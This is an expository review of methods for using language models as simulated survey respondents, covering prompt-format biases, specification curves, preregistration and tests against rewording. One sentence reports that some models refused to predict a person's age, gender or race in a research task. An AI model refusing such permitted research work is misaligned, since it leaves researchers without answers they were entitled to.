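| "Yes or no" | 80% | 70% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
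| "No or yes" | 60% | 50% | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A pull toward the first option adds to the pull toward "yes" in the top row and subtracts from it in the bottom row. So word + position = 0.5 and word − position = 0.1, which makes the word's pull 0.3 and the position's 0.2.

This design can't separate the word "yes" from what it means, because "yes" affirms the question in either order. Huang therefore adds a third feature and has the model answer with a letter. One prompt asks for "A" for yes or "B" for no, and others reverse the letters, the order or both. Crossed with the two verbs, this makes a 2×2×2 design with eight prompts. Each pair of "approve" and "oppose" prompts gives one value of *b*:

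| Letter that means "yes" | Printed first | What the pull contains |
|---|---|---|
| A | "Yes" | verdict + letter A + first position |
| A | "No" | verdict + letter A − first position |
| B | "Yes" | verdict − letter A + first position |
| B | "No" | verdict − letter A − first position |

Averaging the four rows cancels any preference the model has for a particular letter or position. This leaves its tendency to agree with the question, however it has to express that agreement.

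### A balanced test can miss a large pull

GPT-5.6 Luna, run without reasoning, would pass an ordinary check for yes-no bias, because swapping "approve" and "oppose" gave a pull of only −0.08. But in the design with letters, its pull toward the affirmative verdict was +0.42, enough to make an undecided model affirm each of "approve" and "oppose" 71% of the time. In a yes/no format, an opposite pull toward the word "no" can cancel this one, and reversing the order of "yes" and "no" won't reveal the cancellation.

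The pull also appeared with other labels, such as numerals, but it depended on how Huang reversed the question. The main test changed a single verb, "approve" or "oppose". In a second test, each pair of questions described two opposite courses of action in full, and Luna's pull fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, which could be due to chance. The +0.42 therefore applies to Luna's answers to "approve" and "oppose" questions, and correcting all of its yes/no answers by that amount would be a mistake.

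Other models had the reverse problem. The largest biases that an ordinary check found came almost entirely from the word and its position. Turning on reasoning moved Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall pull 0.70 closer to zero, with about 0.52 of the change coming from the word and 0.17 from the position. More reasoning also reduced Luna's pull toward the affirmative, from +0.42 to +0.32 and then +0.22, while its score on the ordinary check stayed between −0.07 and −0.09. A researcher who ran only that check would have concluded that reasoning made no difference. (Asking for reasoning doesn't guarantee it, either. At its low-effort setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning at all on 96.5% of calls.)

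A small pull can also mean that the questions were too easy. If a model firmly opposes an act, it will say so in any format, and the wording has little room to matter. Huang describes this with a curve that depends on the model's opinion of the act, θ, which the study measured separately with rating scales:

*p*± = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(θ ± *m*)/*s*))

Here *m* is how far the wording shifts the model, and *s* is how gradually its verdicts change with its opinion, so a more decisive model has a smaller *s*. Suppose *m* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.2. When the model has no preference (θ = 0), the two versions of the question give 62% and 38%, a gap of 24 points. When it strongly favors the act (θ = 0.8), they give 99% and 97%, a gap of only 2 points, even though the wording shifts the model equally in both cases.

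Two models showed almost no average pull, apparently for different reasons. GPT-5.4 mini, without reasoning, was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis, and wording still barely moved it, so it was steady. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three, and the fitted curves suggest that a pull toward "no" and a pull toward the first option were canceling out. A model could therefore pass a check built from clear-cut questions and still fail on opinion questions, where many simulated people should be near the middle.

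### Removing "yes" and "no"

Huang also asked the models to state in their own words the single course of action they would take. Two other models then classified each reply by which side it took. Both found a clear choice in 97.5% of 23,035 replies. They never disagreed on which side a model had chosen, though in a few cases they disagreed on whether it had chosen one.

In the forum study described earlier, by contrast, two people who sorted free-form advice agreed only 66% of the time. Huang's task was easier because the prompt required a choice between two courses of action. Answers to survey questions with five ordered options would probably be harder to sort.

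Across the dilemmas, the sorted replies typically correlated at 0.87 with the models' ratings of how acceptable each act was, and equally well with the stance *z* from the yes/no questions. The three ways of asking therefore ranked the dilemmas similarly once the pulls were removed, which is good evidence that *z* measures something stable. This agreement doesn't prove that the level of support is right, because a constant error wouldn't change the correlation.

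In the main tests, the models answered without a persona. The same crossed design also works with personas, since a simulated bus driver, for example, can be given both the "approve" and "oppose" wordings. But the wording effects might vary in size or kind from one persona to another. If they do, the variation will look like a difference of opinion between groups.

### Does the persona matter more than the formatting?

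In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) varied the persona as well as the prompt's wording and format, so they could compare the persona's effect with that of changes that should make no difference. They gave 13 open-weight models two personality questionnaires and five different personas. They also used five equivalent versions, mostly based on earlier research, for each of four parts of the prompt. These parts were the persona's wording, the task instruction, the questionnaire item and the symbols for the options, such as 1–5 or A–E. Every combination was included, which made 5 × 5⁴ = 3,125 prompts per item.

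Even with the same persona and item, two equivalent prompts produced substantially different answers. On the Big Five questionnaire, the average Wasserstein distance between the two sets of answers ranged from 0.50 to 1.05 steps on a five-point scale, depending on the model. Changing the task instruction or the option symbols generally shifted the answers more than paraphrasing the persona or the item. Researchers who test only paraphrases of the question may therefore miss the larger shifts.

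To compare these changes with the persona, Schwager and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in the response distributions each part explained:

Artifact share = variation explained by the four equivalent changes / (that variation + variation explained by the persona)

If the persona explained 20% of the variation and the four other parts together explained 40%, the artifact share would be 40 / 60 = 67%. In most of the models, the share was above 50% for most items, so the meaningless changes together explained more of the variation than the persona did. The persona mattered more in the larger models, but some items were still above 50% even at 14 billion parameters.

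The 50% threshold is demanding because it compares the combined influence of four parts of the prompt with that of the persona alone. If all five parts mattered equally, the artifact share would be 80%, so the persona can still be the most influential single part when the share is 60%. The result also depends on the personas, which came from a general-purpose collection and may contain little information about traits such as neuroticism. If so, even a perfect model would have little basis for its answers.

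All the models were small (0.6 to 14 billion parameters), and the researchers inferred answers from token probabilities, which Ahnert and colleagues found to be among the least steady ways to collect answers. Larger models that write out their choices could do much better. The same design would work equally well on them, and a pollster could run it on a few personas before buying a full silicon sample.

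A model can also pass part of this test if its answers hardly depend on the prompt. Llama 3.2 1B's answers hardly changed in response to some of the changes or to the personas, so a test without the personas would have made the model look reliable.

### When fixing one bias makes another worse

Much of the variation in Schwager and colleagues' study came from interactions between parts of the prompt, where the effect of one part depended on the version of another. Brucks and Toubia (2025) give a clear example in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*. They showed GPT-4 three sets of items, such as countries, and asked which of the last two sets was closer to the first. They had drawn the sets at random, so GPT-4 should have chosen the second and third about equally often overall.

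Each comparison had 2⁵ = 32 versions, which varied the type of label, the order of the labels, the order of the sets, the question ("closer" or "farther") and whether the model had to explain its answer. GPT-4 chose the first option 63% of the time overall, but that average conceals large differences:

| Feature | First option chosen |
|---|---|
| Letters (A, B, C) | 54% |
| Symbols (#, %, *) | 73% |
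| "Closer" | 70% |
| "Farther" | 56% |
| No explanation | 68% |
| Explanation | 58% |

With letters, GPT-4 also preferred the label B to C, choosing it 74% of the time. Replacing the letters with symbols nearly removed that preference, since it chose % over * only 54% of the time. But the table shows that the symbols made the preference for the first option much stronger. A researcher who tested only for label preference would have recommended symbols without knowing that they increased this other bias.

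Telling GPT-4 that the order and labels were random had almost no effect, and the same disclosure reversed Llama 3.1's order bias and made it larger. In the pricing study, by contrast, Gui and Toubia got better answers by disclosing that the price was random. These results are compatible, because disclosure may stop a model from inferring things about a shopper from the price, while a tendency to choose B doesn't depend on such inferences.

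When Brucks and Toubia took the majority answer across all 32 versions, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 each chose the second set almost exactly 50% of the time. The balanced design nearly guarantees that result, and the researchers note that choosing at random would also produce 50%. In a more useful test, they compared GPT-4's answers with a separate, rough measure of how similar the items were, and the majority answer was more accurate than answers from single prompts. The least biased prompt differed between GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, which are both old models now, so a format that worked well for either may not suit a newer one.

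### Dividing the credit for an answer

If the effect of each change to a prompt depends on the other changes, no single number describes how much a change matters. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2024) handles this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the contributors that produced it. The current version tests four newer open-weight models on choices between two flights, hotels or phones.

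In the main example, Flight A costs $200 and takes five hours, and Flight B costs $350 and takes two. Meta's Muse Glimmer chose the cheaper flight with 44% probability. Adding four invisible characters after the question raised that probability to 53%. Asking the same question many times wouldn't expose the problem, because every repetition would contain the same characters.

Mohammadi measures answers in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of A divided by the probability of B. A score of 0 means both are equally likely. Raising Flight A's price to $350 lowered the score by 3.25, which takes the probability of choosing it from 44% to about 3%. Mohammadi then made ten small edits to the prompt, such as replacing "Flight" with "Option" or a comma with a semicolon. These edits didn't change the offer, but they reduced the measured effect of the same price increase by about a quarter,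 to 2.50.

A change's Shapley value is the average amount the score moves when that change is added, taken over every order in which the changes can be applied one at a time. If the ten edits counted as one change, the price increase could come only first or second, and its value would be (−3.25 − 2.50) / 2 ≈ −2.88. Mohammadi treated the edits separately, so with the price increase there are 11 changes and 2¹¹ = 2,048 prompts for each pair of flights.

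For Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8 27B, the ten edits together received more credit than the price change on half of the 16 flight questions. For two Gemma models, the price change received more credit on three quarters of them. A handful of harmless choices can therefore add up to an effect as large as the one a study is designed to measure. However, the total for the edits ignores direction and tends to grow with the number of edits, so it doesn't show that a single edit, such as adding a semicolon, matters as much as a $150 price change.

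Researchers can also use the combinations to check whether an effect holds under other wordings. Adding "only" before "$200" made Muse Glimmer more likely to choose the cheaper flight with the original prompt, but this effect depended on the rest of the wording. Across all 1,024 combinations of the ten edits, adding "only" raised the probability of that choice in 347, lowered it in 429 and made no difference in 248.

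A second analysis measures how much each word in a single prompt contributes to the score. It replaces every word with an underscore, then restores the words one at a time in 1,000 random orders and records how much each one changes the score. For Muse Glimmer's flight question, the two prices and two travel times accounted for only 11.2% of the measured influence. The most influential piece was the "B" in the instruction to answer "A or B".

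This second analysis provides less evidence about bias than the first. Most of its prompts are rows of underscores that no researcher would use, and the result depends on how the prompt is divided. For Qwen, the typical share for prices and times was 19% when every word was separate and 65% when all the other words were pooled into one piece. All four models also chose the better flight with a probability above 90% whenever one was plainly better, so they could read the prices.

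A sentence can receive a small share of the credit and still have a large effect. In a prompt for Gemma 4 12B, "You are a consumer", which doesn't describe anyone's tastes, received about 1% of the credit. Yet adding it cut the probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 92% to 56%. The sentence mainly changed how the model responded to the other words, which then received the credit. Researchers using simulated subjects should therefore also run the prompt with and without the persona, which takes two prompts instead of the roughly 50,000 that the word analysis needs.

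The number of prompts required also limits the larger designs. With 1,000 personas, the analysis of ten edits and a price change would take more than two million prompts per question. Running the analysis on a few personas first would show which features need balancing in the full sample. If even that takes too many prompts, Brucks and Toubia recommend at least balancing the order and the labels, which takes four prompts for two options.

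## How far can the choice of prompt change a study's conclusion?

A crossed design can show which parts of a prompt move a model's answers, but a researcher who reports only one combination hides this from readers. Someone simulating opinions about the library plan might choose among three models, three persona formats, four question wordings, two option orders and three ways of collecting answers. That makes 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 216 possible sets of choices, called specifications. If they lead to different conclusions, the published conclusion depends partly on which specification the researcher happened to use.

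Social scientists call this freedom analytic flexibility. It also affects research on people, because a researcher who tries enough reasonable analyses will often find one with a striking result. If a treatment has no effect and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 independent tests is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%. Specifications of one simulation aren't independent, so the real figure would differ, but the risk still grows with each attempt. A researcher may run this risk without cheating, by adjusting the prompt until the answers look sensible and then stopping.

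Vaccaro (2026) argues in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that language models make the problem worse because another run costs pennies and takes seconds. In studies of people, recruitment costs limit how many versions researchers can try.

### How a specification curve works

To make a specification curve, the researcher lists the defensible choices, runs every combination and sorts the results from lowest to highest. The chart shows the sorted results above a grid that marks the choices behind each one. If one model produced all the low results and another all the high ones, the conclusion depends on the choice of model.

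Often a study's conclusion depends on a combination of choices. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents analyzed survey data on immigration and welfare in 4,392 ways. Some analyses gave a positive effect and others a negative one, but no single choice fully separated the two groups.

Vaccaro built a specification curve for anchoring, the pull that a number seen earlier has on a later estimate. The study combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and the answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, for a total of 2,430 specifications. On the study's index, 0 means no anchoring, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from below 0, meaning that estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.

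Some of this spread may be legitimate, since people's anchoring could also vary with the question and the size of the anchor. Vaccaro presents the curve as an illustration, not as an estimate of how strongly models anchor. The curve does show how a robustness check can mislead, because a researcher who tested nine models could report any three of them, and there are 84 ways to choose three. Agreement among three models is much weaker evidence if the researcher left out six others that disagreed.

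### 252 ways to simulate 85 people

*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) measured how much such choices matter for silicon samples. The first of its two studies used data from 85 people in a large psychology dataset who had completed two questionnaires. One measures belief in a just world, the idea that people generally get what they deserve. The other compares a person's gut feelings toward African Americans and European Americans. The two scores correlated at 0.26.

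Cummins varied four parts of the simulation:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Model | Nine, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-5 mini and Llama 3.3 70B |
| Setting | Low or high reasoning effort for four models, four temperatures for the other five |
| Persona | No demographic details, age and gender only, or extensive details |
| Presentation | All eight questions at once, one questionnaire at a time, or one question at a time |

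The models and settings make 4 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 28 combinations, and the three personas and three presentations bring the total to 252 specifications. The model simulated all 85 people under each one. Cummins didn't paraphrase the questions, so the differences come from the models, their settings, the personas and the presentations.

The simulated correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 across the 232 specifications that gave usable results. Depending on the specification, a researcher could have reported a strong positive relationship, none at all or a moderate negative one. Even a change of temperature made a large difference. These are the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo with extensive personas and one question at a time:

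| Temperature | Simulated correlation (people: 0.26) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.24 |
| 1.5 | −0.18 |

The correlation doesn't rise or fall steadily with temperature, so chance probably explains part of these differences. With 85 simulated people, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.1.

The average over all specifications was 0.21, close to the human figure. But this average depends on which specifications a researcher includes, and a researcher who ran only one could have gotten a result anywhere in the range.

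Cummins also looked for specifications that did well on every measure and found little consistency. Extensive personas generally helped models rank individuals, but the rank correlation with real people never exceeded 0.40. Specifications that ranked people better on belief in a just world tended to be slightly worse at recovering the correlation between the two questionnaires. A researcher therefore needs to decide what a specification should do well before looking for the best one.

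### How much of the spread comes from the small sample?

A sample of 85 people gives only a rough estimate of the true correlation. The 95% interval around 0.26 runs from 0.05 to 0.45. Cummins repeatedly split the people into two halves and found a median gap of 0.24 between the halves' correlations. The median gap between the correlations in the simulated samples and those in the human halves was 0.26.

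A typical simulated sample thus came about as close to a group of 42 or 43 real people as another group of that size did. But a group that small gives a poor estimate of a correlation of this size, so the result is better evidence of the human benchmark's weakness than of the simulations' strength.

It also reports that in 99.7% of the splits, at least one specification beat the other half of the humans, although on average only 45.4% of specifications did. A researcher who chose the specification after seeing the results could therefore nearly always present a simulation that seemed to outperform real people.

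The specification that won most often, in 89% of the splits where it could be scored, gave GPT-5 nano no demographic details and presented each questionnaire in a separate call. Every simulated person therefore had the same prompt, and nothing connected a person's answers on one questionnaire with those on the other. Any correlation between the two could only have arisen by chance, and there were so many specifications that a chance correlation was enough to win.

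The small human sample can't explain why results differ between specifications, since they all simulated the same 85 people. Randomness between runs can't explain most of the difference either. At temperature zero, where a model's answers barely vary, 31 specifications still covered the whole range from −0.40 to 0.78. Some of the extreme values may come from samples in which nearly everyone gave the same answers, because a few exceptions then determine the correlation. The study is strong evidence that the choice of specification changes the result, but much weaker evidence of how wrong each specification is.

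### A well-known result with 66 specifications

Cummins's second study re-examined part of the 2023 paper in which Argyle and colleagues introduced silicon sampling. They had tested whether GPT-3 could reproduce how strongly people's characteristics and opinions, such as party and vote choice, are related. They gave the model a real person's answers to all but one of the questions and had it predict the missing answer.

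Cummins repeated the task for 500 people from the 2016 American National Election Studies, using 11 characteristics and opinions. The 66 specifications combined four newer models and their settings with three prompt styles (an interview, a narrative and bullet points) and two profile lengths. The shorter profile left out details such as party, ideology and vote.

Cummins scored each specification by calculating Cramér's V for every pair of items in both the human and simulated data. Cramér's V measures how closely two sets of categories are related, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for perfectly related. Cummins then correlated the human and simulated values to see whether the pairs that were strongly related in the human data also tended to be strongly related in the simulated data. The correlation was 0.72 for Argyle and colleagues' original data. Across the 53 new specifications with enough usable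 answers, it ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58.

Some of the other 13 specifications failed because models refused to predict a person's age, gender or race. Without those three items, Cummins could analyze all 66 specifications, and the range was wider, from 0.01 to 0.86.

Wording accounts for only part of this spread. The best specification used GPT-3.5 Turbo at temperature 1.5, with the narrative style and full information. The worst used Llama 3.3 at temperature 0, with the interview style and the shorter profile. They differ in all four choices, so comparing them doesn't show which choice mattered. A model that isn't given someone's party or ideology also has less information to work with, however well the researcher phrases the prompt.

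The choice of score also affects the conclusion. Some of the new specifications beat the original when scored by correlation. But when Cummins measured the average gap between the human and simulated values of Cramér's V, the original was off by 0.05 and every new specification was off by at least 0.08. A new specification could get the pattern of strong and weak relationships right but be further off on how strong they were.

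A specification that worked in one study also may not work in another. GPT-3.5 Turbo with full information at temperature 1.5 was typically excellent in this study. But in the first study, the same model and temperature with extensive personas did worse than most other specifications at recovering the correlation between the questionnaires.

### The direction is steadier than the size

In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh built a specification curve for political opinions. They used six models and three questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies, and varied the persona, question framing, system prompt register, temperature and number of example answers. The possible choices gave 2,592 combinations, and they report 600 specifications.

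To compare the choices, they calculated the share of the variance that each one explains, written η² (eta squared):

η² = variance of the averages for each option of a choice / variance of all results

Here is an invented example with two framings and two models, showing support for a policy:

| | Model A | Model B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing 1 | 40% | 50% | 45% |
| Framing 2 | 60% | 70% | 65% |
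| Average | 50% | 60% | 55% |

The four results are 15, 5, 5 and 15 points from the overall average of 55%, so their variance is (225 + 25 + 25 + 225) / 4 = 125. The framing averages are each 10 points from that average, for a variance of 100, and the model averages are each 5 points from it, for a variance of 25. Framing therefore explains 100 / 125 = 80% of the variance, and the model explains the other 20%.

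The wording of a question can matter more than the choice of model, but it doesn't always. In the actual study, framing explained 16.0% of the variance on gun control, while the choice of model, the second-largest factor, explained 6.5%. On the other two questions, the choice of model explained the most variance.

These shares of the variance depend on which framings and models researchers include. Framing would have looked unimportant if the study had compared two nearly identical framings, and so would the choice of model if it had compared six versions of the same one. Even on gun control, factors other than framing accounted for 84% of the variance.

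The difference between simulated Democrats and Republicans was more robust. It had a consistent direction in 95% of specifications on two of the questions and 83% on the third, well above the threshold of about 49% that Crainic and colleagues derived by shuffling the data. But on the questions they considered well posed, the simulated gap was 1.71 to 2.17 times as large as the real one. A researcher could therefore have used nearly any of these prompts to find out which party supports a policy more, but the agreement among them doesn't mean that the size of the simulated gap is accurate.

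Other broad conclusions can hold when the prompt changes. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) compared a role-playing prompt, a request for a prediction and a minimal instruction, and tried a second temperature. In every case, more complete profiles improved predictions of individual answers, with diminishing returns, and larger models were more accurate and gained more from the extra detail. Both conclusions are about what makes a simulation better or worse, which is easier to establish than what people actually think. For conclusions about what people think, Shor and colleagues report severe sensitivity to the wording of the prompt.

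### Simulations that agree with one another

If a silicon sample gives the same result every time, it might seem safe to trust. Steffen Jahn and colleagues tested this idea by repeating a survey about plant-based meat alternatives in three weekly waves. They created 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini, and surveyed three samples of real people. The blog post *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) summarizes the results:

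| How the researchers obtained respondents | Consistency between waves |
|---|---|
| One prompt for a whole batch | 0.59 |
| Respondents built up one after another | 0.75 |
| A diverse set of personas first, then a larger sample based on them | 0.86 |
| Real people | 0.87 |

The figures are average pass rates on the researchers' consistency checks. By this standard, the best method was about as repeatable as a survey of real people. But average agreement with the human answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly all the synthetic conditions. The more elaborate methods improved the simulations' repeatability much more than their resemblance to people.

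Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) note in *Plausible but Not Valid* that Bisbee and colleagues found synthetic samples that matched human averages but not the relationships between people's characteristics and their answers. Bisbee and colleagues' 2024 study used ChatGPT to simulate how warmly Americans feel toward social and political groups. Its results changed with the details in the persona, and the same prompt gave noticeably different answers in April and July 2023, after OpenAI had updated the model. Jahn and colleagues' results suggest that better methods can largely solve this reproducibility problem without bringing the answers much closer to human ones.

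A narrow specification curve likewise shows only that the choices tested make little difference to the result. Every specification could still share the same error, as the exaggerated party gap illustrates.

### Fixing the prompt in advance

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, methods and analysis plan before collecting data. Psychologists adopted it after many published findings failed to replicate. In one large 2015 project, 97% of the original studies had statistically significant results, but only 36% of the replications did.

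Vaccaro proposes a preregistration template for experiments on language models. Researchers using it must report the exact model version, all the settings, the full text of every prompt and the rules for handling refusals. They must also disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. Trying 15 prompts is legitimate, but readers should know about it, since the researcher may have kept the fifteenth because it gave the expected answer.

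Horton and colleagues doubted the value of preregistration when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap, fast experiments make preregistration more necessary, since nothing else discourages researchers from searching at length for a good result. Skeptics can also run other specifications cheaply, but they would first have to suspect a problem and then do the work, and shared code reproduces only the version that the researcher chose to publish.

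The template can't stop someone from trying several prompts first, registering the one they liked best and lying about the search. It also can't show what would have happened with a different prompt. *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates* (2026), a preregistered study of media use in South Korea, used existing simulated answers from two models and didn't vary how those answers were generated. Its conclusions hold for those answers but might have changed with a different persona or wording.

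Careful planning doesn't make a model's answers more human. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fixed their analysis plan before querying any model and disclosed two later additions. They gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had them complete workplace questionnaires. The best model scored 0.81 for similarity to the human data, compared with 0.82 for a statistical method based on other employees' answers and 0.89 for the same people's real answers. Neither an instruction to avoid bias nor examples of real people's answers closed the gap. The advance plan makes this disappointing result more credible, because the researchers couldn't adjust the scoring after seeing it.

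### Reporting every specification

A researcher can also register a set of specifications and promise to report them all. Vaccaro recommends listing the models, prompts and settings in advance, along with a rule for combining the results, such as a specification curve or a worst-case summary. This prevents the researcher from dropping prompts that gave unwanted results.

A specification curve is only as good as the prompts and settings behind it. A hundred near-copies of one prompt will make the curve too narrow, and unreasonable settings can make it too wide. Cummins included a temperature of 1.5, although some models produced nonsense at that setting. This didn't widen the range of results, because the specifications at temperature zero covered the same range. The curve also only describes the spread, so researchers need a formal test to decide whether an effect is larger than rewording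 alone would produce.

*GUIDE-LLM* (Feuerriegel, Barrie, Crockett and colleagues, 2026) is a reporting checklist for behavioral and social scientists who use language models. More than 80 experts helped design it, according to LMU's *We introduce GUIDE-LLM* (2026). In the main part, researchers report the exact model version, the settings, the prompts word for word, any changes made to them during the study, and how they processed and checked the output. Comparing the results with those from other prompts or models is optional, so a researcher can complete the main part after running a single specification. These details help others repeat the study but don't show whether its conclusion depends on the prompt. Crainic and colleagues propose a separate reporting standard for prompt specifications.

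Even basic reporting would improve on the practices described in *Validating LLMs in social science*. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) searched 2,143 papers from eight leading journals and found 27 that used language models to measure something, covering 50 measurement tasks. The papers reported no validation for eight of these tasks. Researchers often justified their prompts by intuition or by examples that may not carry over to a new task, and only four papers explained how they turned the model's text into a number or category. Most of the tasks involved labeling texts, and only two papers simulated survey respondents, so the review describes the use of language models in social science generally rather than as simulated subjects in particular.

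### Keeping some human answers back

Cummins suggests borrowing a method from machine learning, where developers test a model on data they didn't use to build it. The researcher uses half of a set of human answers to choose a specification, then tests that specification on the other half. This guards against relying on a specification that matched the first half only by luck.

Cummins tried this on both studies. In the second, the best specification on the first half of the 500 people scored 0.877, and it still scored 0.804 on the other half. In the first study, the method failed:

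| | Human correlation | Simulated correlation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half used to choose the specification | 0.165 | 0.169 | 0.003 |
| Half held back | 0.357 | −0.02 | 0.381 |

(The errors come from unrounded correlations.)

The near-perfect match on the first half was almost inevitable. The 232 correlations in the full sample range from −0.40 to 0.78, about 0.005 apart on average, so one of them is likely to fall very close to almost any human figure in that range. On the second half, the human correlation rose by 0.19 and the simulated one fell by 0.19, so the error came about equally from a bad specification and from a human target that was unreliable because it was based on only about 42 people.

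A larger human sample would help. Estimating a correlation of 0.26 to within 0.1 in either direction, with 95% confidence, takes about 330 people, and a researcher who splits the sample needs that many in each half. Cummins asks why researchers who have to collect human data anyway, and then choose carefully among specifications, wouldn't put that effort into surveying people instead. The answer depends partly on how many other questions the simulation can then answer reliably. Cummins's results give little reason to expect many, since a specification that did well on one task or measure often did poorly on another.

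## How can a simulated effect be tested against rewording?

Suppose a town wants to know whether support for closing its library on Sundays is higher when people are told that the plan saves money (message A) or that it gives staff a day off (message B). A specification curve would show only how much the gap in support between A and B varies from prompt to prompt. To test whether wording alone could explain the gap, a researcher writes several paraphrases of each message and checks whether the gap between the messages is clearly larger than the differences among paraphrases of the same message.

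### Why thousands of answers are not enough

Running a prompt more times gives a more precise figure for that exact wording, including any effect of its quirks. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked Llama 3 8B whether the statistician "RA Fisher" was great, and then asked about "R.A. Fisher". After 168,700 runs of each version, the shares of "yes" were 87.0% and 94.8%. A standard test gave a p-value of practically zero, meaning that a difference at least this large would almost never occur if the two versions really had the same share. The test is correct that the shares differ, but surveys aren't usually meant to measure the effect of punctuation. The periods may not be the only change, since one figure caption gives the second question as "Was he a great man?"

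Adding simulated people does little to show whether an effect would survive rewording, because they all read the same sentences. If one paraphrase of message A sounds cold, it can lower support across the whole sample. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that treating repeated model answers as independent participants inflates the effective sample size and makes confidence intervals too narrow.

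A simple linear model shows how much this matters. Write persona *i*'s answer to paraphrase *j* of message A as

*Y* = *μ*(A) + *a*ᵢ + *u*ⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ

Here *μ*(A) is the average support that message A produces, *a*ᵢ is persona *i*'s own leaning, *u*ⱼ is the shift that phrasing *j* causes in every persona, and *e*ᵢⱼ is the remaining noise. Message B has its own paraphrases, each with its own shift. The phrasing shifts have variance *s*², and the noise has variance σ². There are *N* personas and *M* paraphrases per message.

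Averaging over *M* paraphrases reduces the variance of the phrasing shifts to *s*²/*M*. When the researcher subtracts one message's average from the other's, the personas' leanings cancel, because the same personas read both messages. The phrasing shifts don't cancel, because they belong to different sentences, so their variances add up:

Variance of the difference = 2*s*²/*M* + 2σ²/(*NM*)

Only the second term contains *N*, so more personas can't reduce the first. For example, let *s* be 5 points and σ be 50 points, the largest possible value for a yes/no answer:

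| Personas | Paraphrases per message | Answers per message | Phrasing term | Noise term | Standard deviation of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 10 | 1 | 3.3 points |
| 100,000 | 5 | 500,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 3.2 points |
| 250 | 20 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.9 points |

Quadrupling the number of paraphrases nearly halves the error at no extra cost, while using a hundred times as many personas barely improves the estimate. A researcher who treated the answers in the first row as independent would calculate a standard deviation of 1 point and count any gap above about 2 points as significant. They would then find a significant difference between two equally persuasive messages about 55% of the time.

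Experiments on people have the same problem when every participant reads the same few sentences. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) traces the warning about this problem to Clark, who in 1973 called it the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Psychologists now often use mixed-effects models, which treat both the sentences and the participants as samples from larger sets. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends that replications also use new stimuli, and often more of them.

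The size of *s* depends on the task. When *Bias Cascade* reworded only the instruction that sets the agents' role, the score for reproducing the direction of human effects ranged from 0.220 to 0.593, compared with 0.453 for the original wording. Doubling the number of agents raised the score only to 0.520, which was not a significant difference. Those agents interacted with one another, so survey answers may vary less with wording. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026), rewording changed agreement scores by at most 13.3 points, and in all four comparisons it changed them less than redesigning the agents did. That check used only three wordings, so it gives at best a rough idea of the spread.

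### False differences between sneakers and sneakers

Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, measured how often differences in phrasing cause false positives in standard tests. They created 100 shopper personas and 50 paraphrases of a customer's wish to buy sneakers, such as "I'm looking to purchase some new trainers." Ten models from the Mistral 3 and Qwen 3 families played the personas and, after reading a paraphrase, answered whether they would be interested in buying the product, with 20 runs for every combination of persona and paraphrase.

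The researchers then split the sneaker paraphrases into two groups and tested whether the personas preferred one group to the other. Both groups describe the same product, so a test at the usual 5% level should find a difference about 5% of the time. In some set-ups, the standard tests found a difference more than 80% of the time.

One of these was the sign test, which counts how many personas lean toward each message and checks whether fair coin flips could plausibly give such a split. If 40 of 50 personas lean toward one group of sentences, the test treats them as 40 separate votes, although a single odd sentence may have moved them all. Using more personas made the test less reliable. With 10 personas, it gave false alarms in at most 32% of samples for any model, compared with 31% to 72% with 50 personas for the nine models whose answers varied (the tenth always answered "yes").

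Some of the paraphrases are loose, since "running shoes" and "stylish sneakers" don't mean quite the same thing as "sneakers". Stricter paraphrases would probably have caused fewer false alarms, but the comparison is still fair because both groups came from the same list.

### The sign-flip test

Helm and Priebe's solution is a permutation test that counts pairs of paraphrases instead of personas. Here is an invented example with six paraphrases of each library message:

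| Pair | Support after message A | Support after message B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 51% | +7 |
| 2 | 52% | 48% | +4 |
| 3 | 60% | 54% | +6 |
| 4 | 53% | 50% | +3 |
| 5 | 56% | 51% | +5 |
| 6 | 49% | 50% | −1 |

1. For each pair, average the answers over all personas and runs, and subtract B from A. This gives the last column.
2. Average the differences. The result is 24 / 6 = +4 points.
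3. Flip the signs of the differences in every possible way, and calculate the average each time. Six pairs give 2⁶ = 64 combinations.
4. Count the combinations whose average is at least as far from zero as the real one. Their share is the p-value.

Flipping signs is reasonable because, if the messages were equally persuasive, either sentence in a pair would be equally likely to do better, so the +7 could just as easily have been −7.

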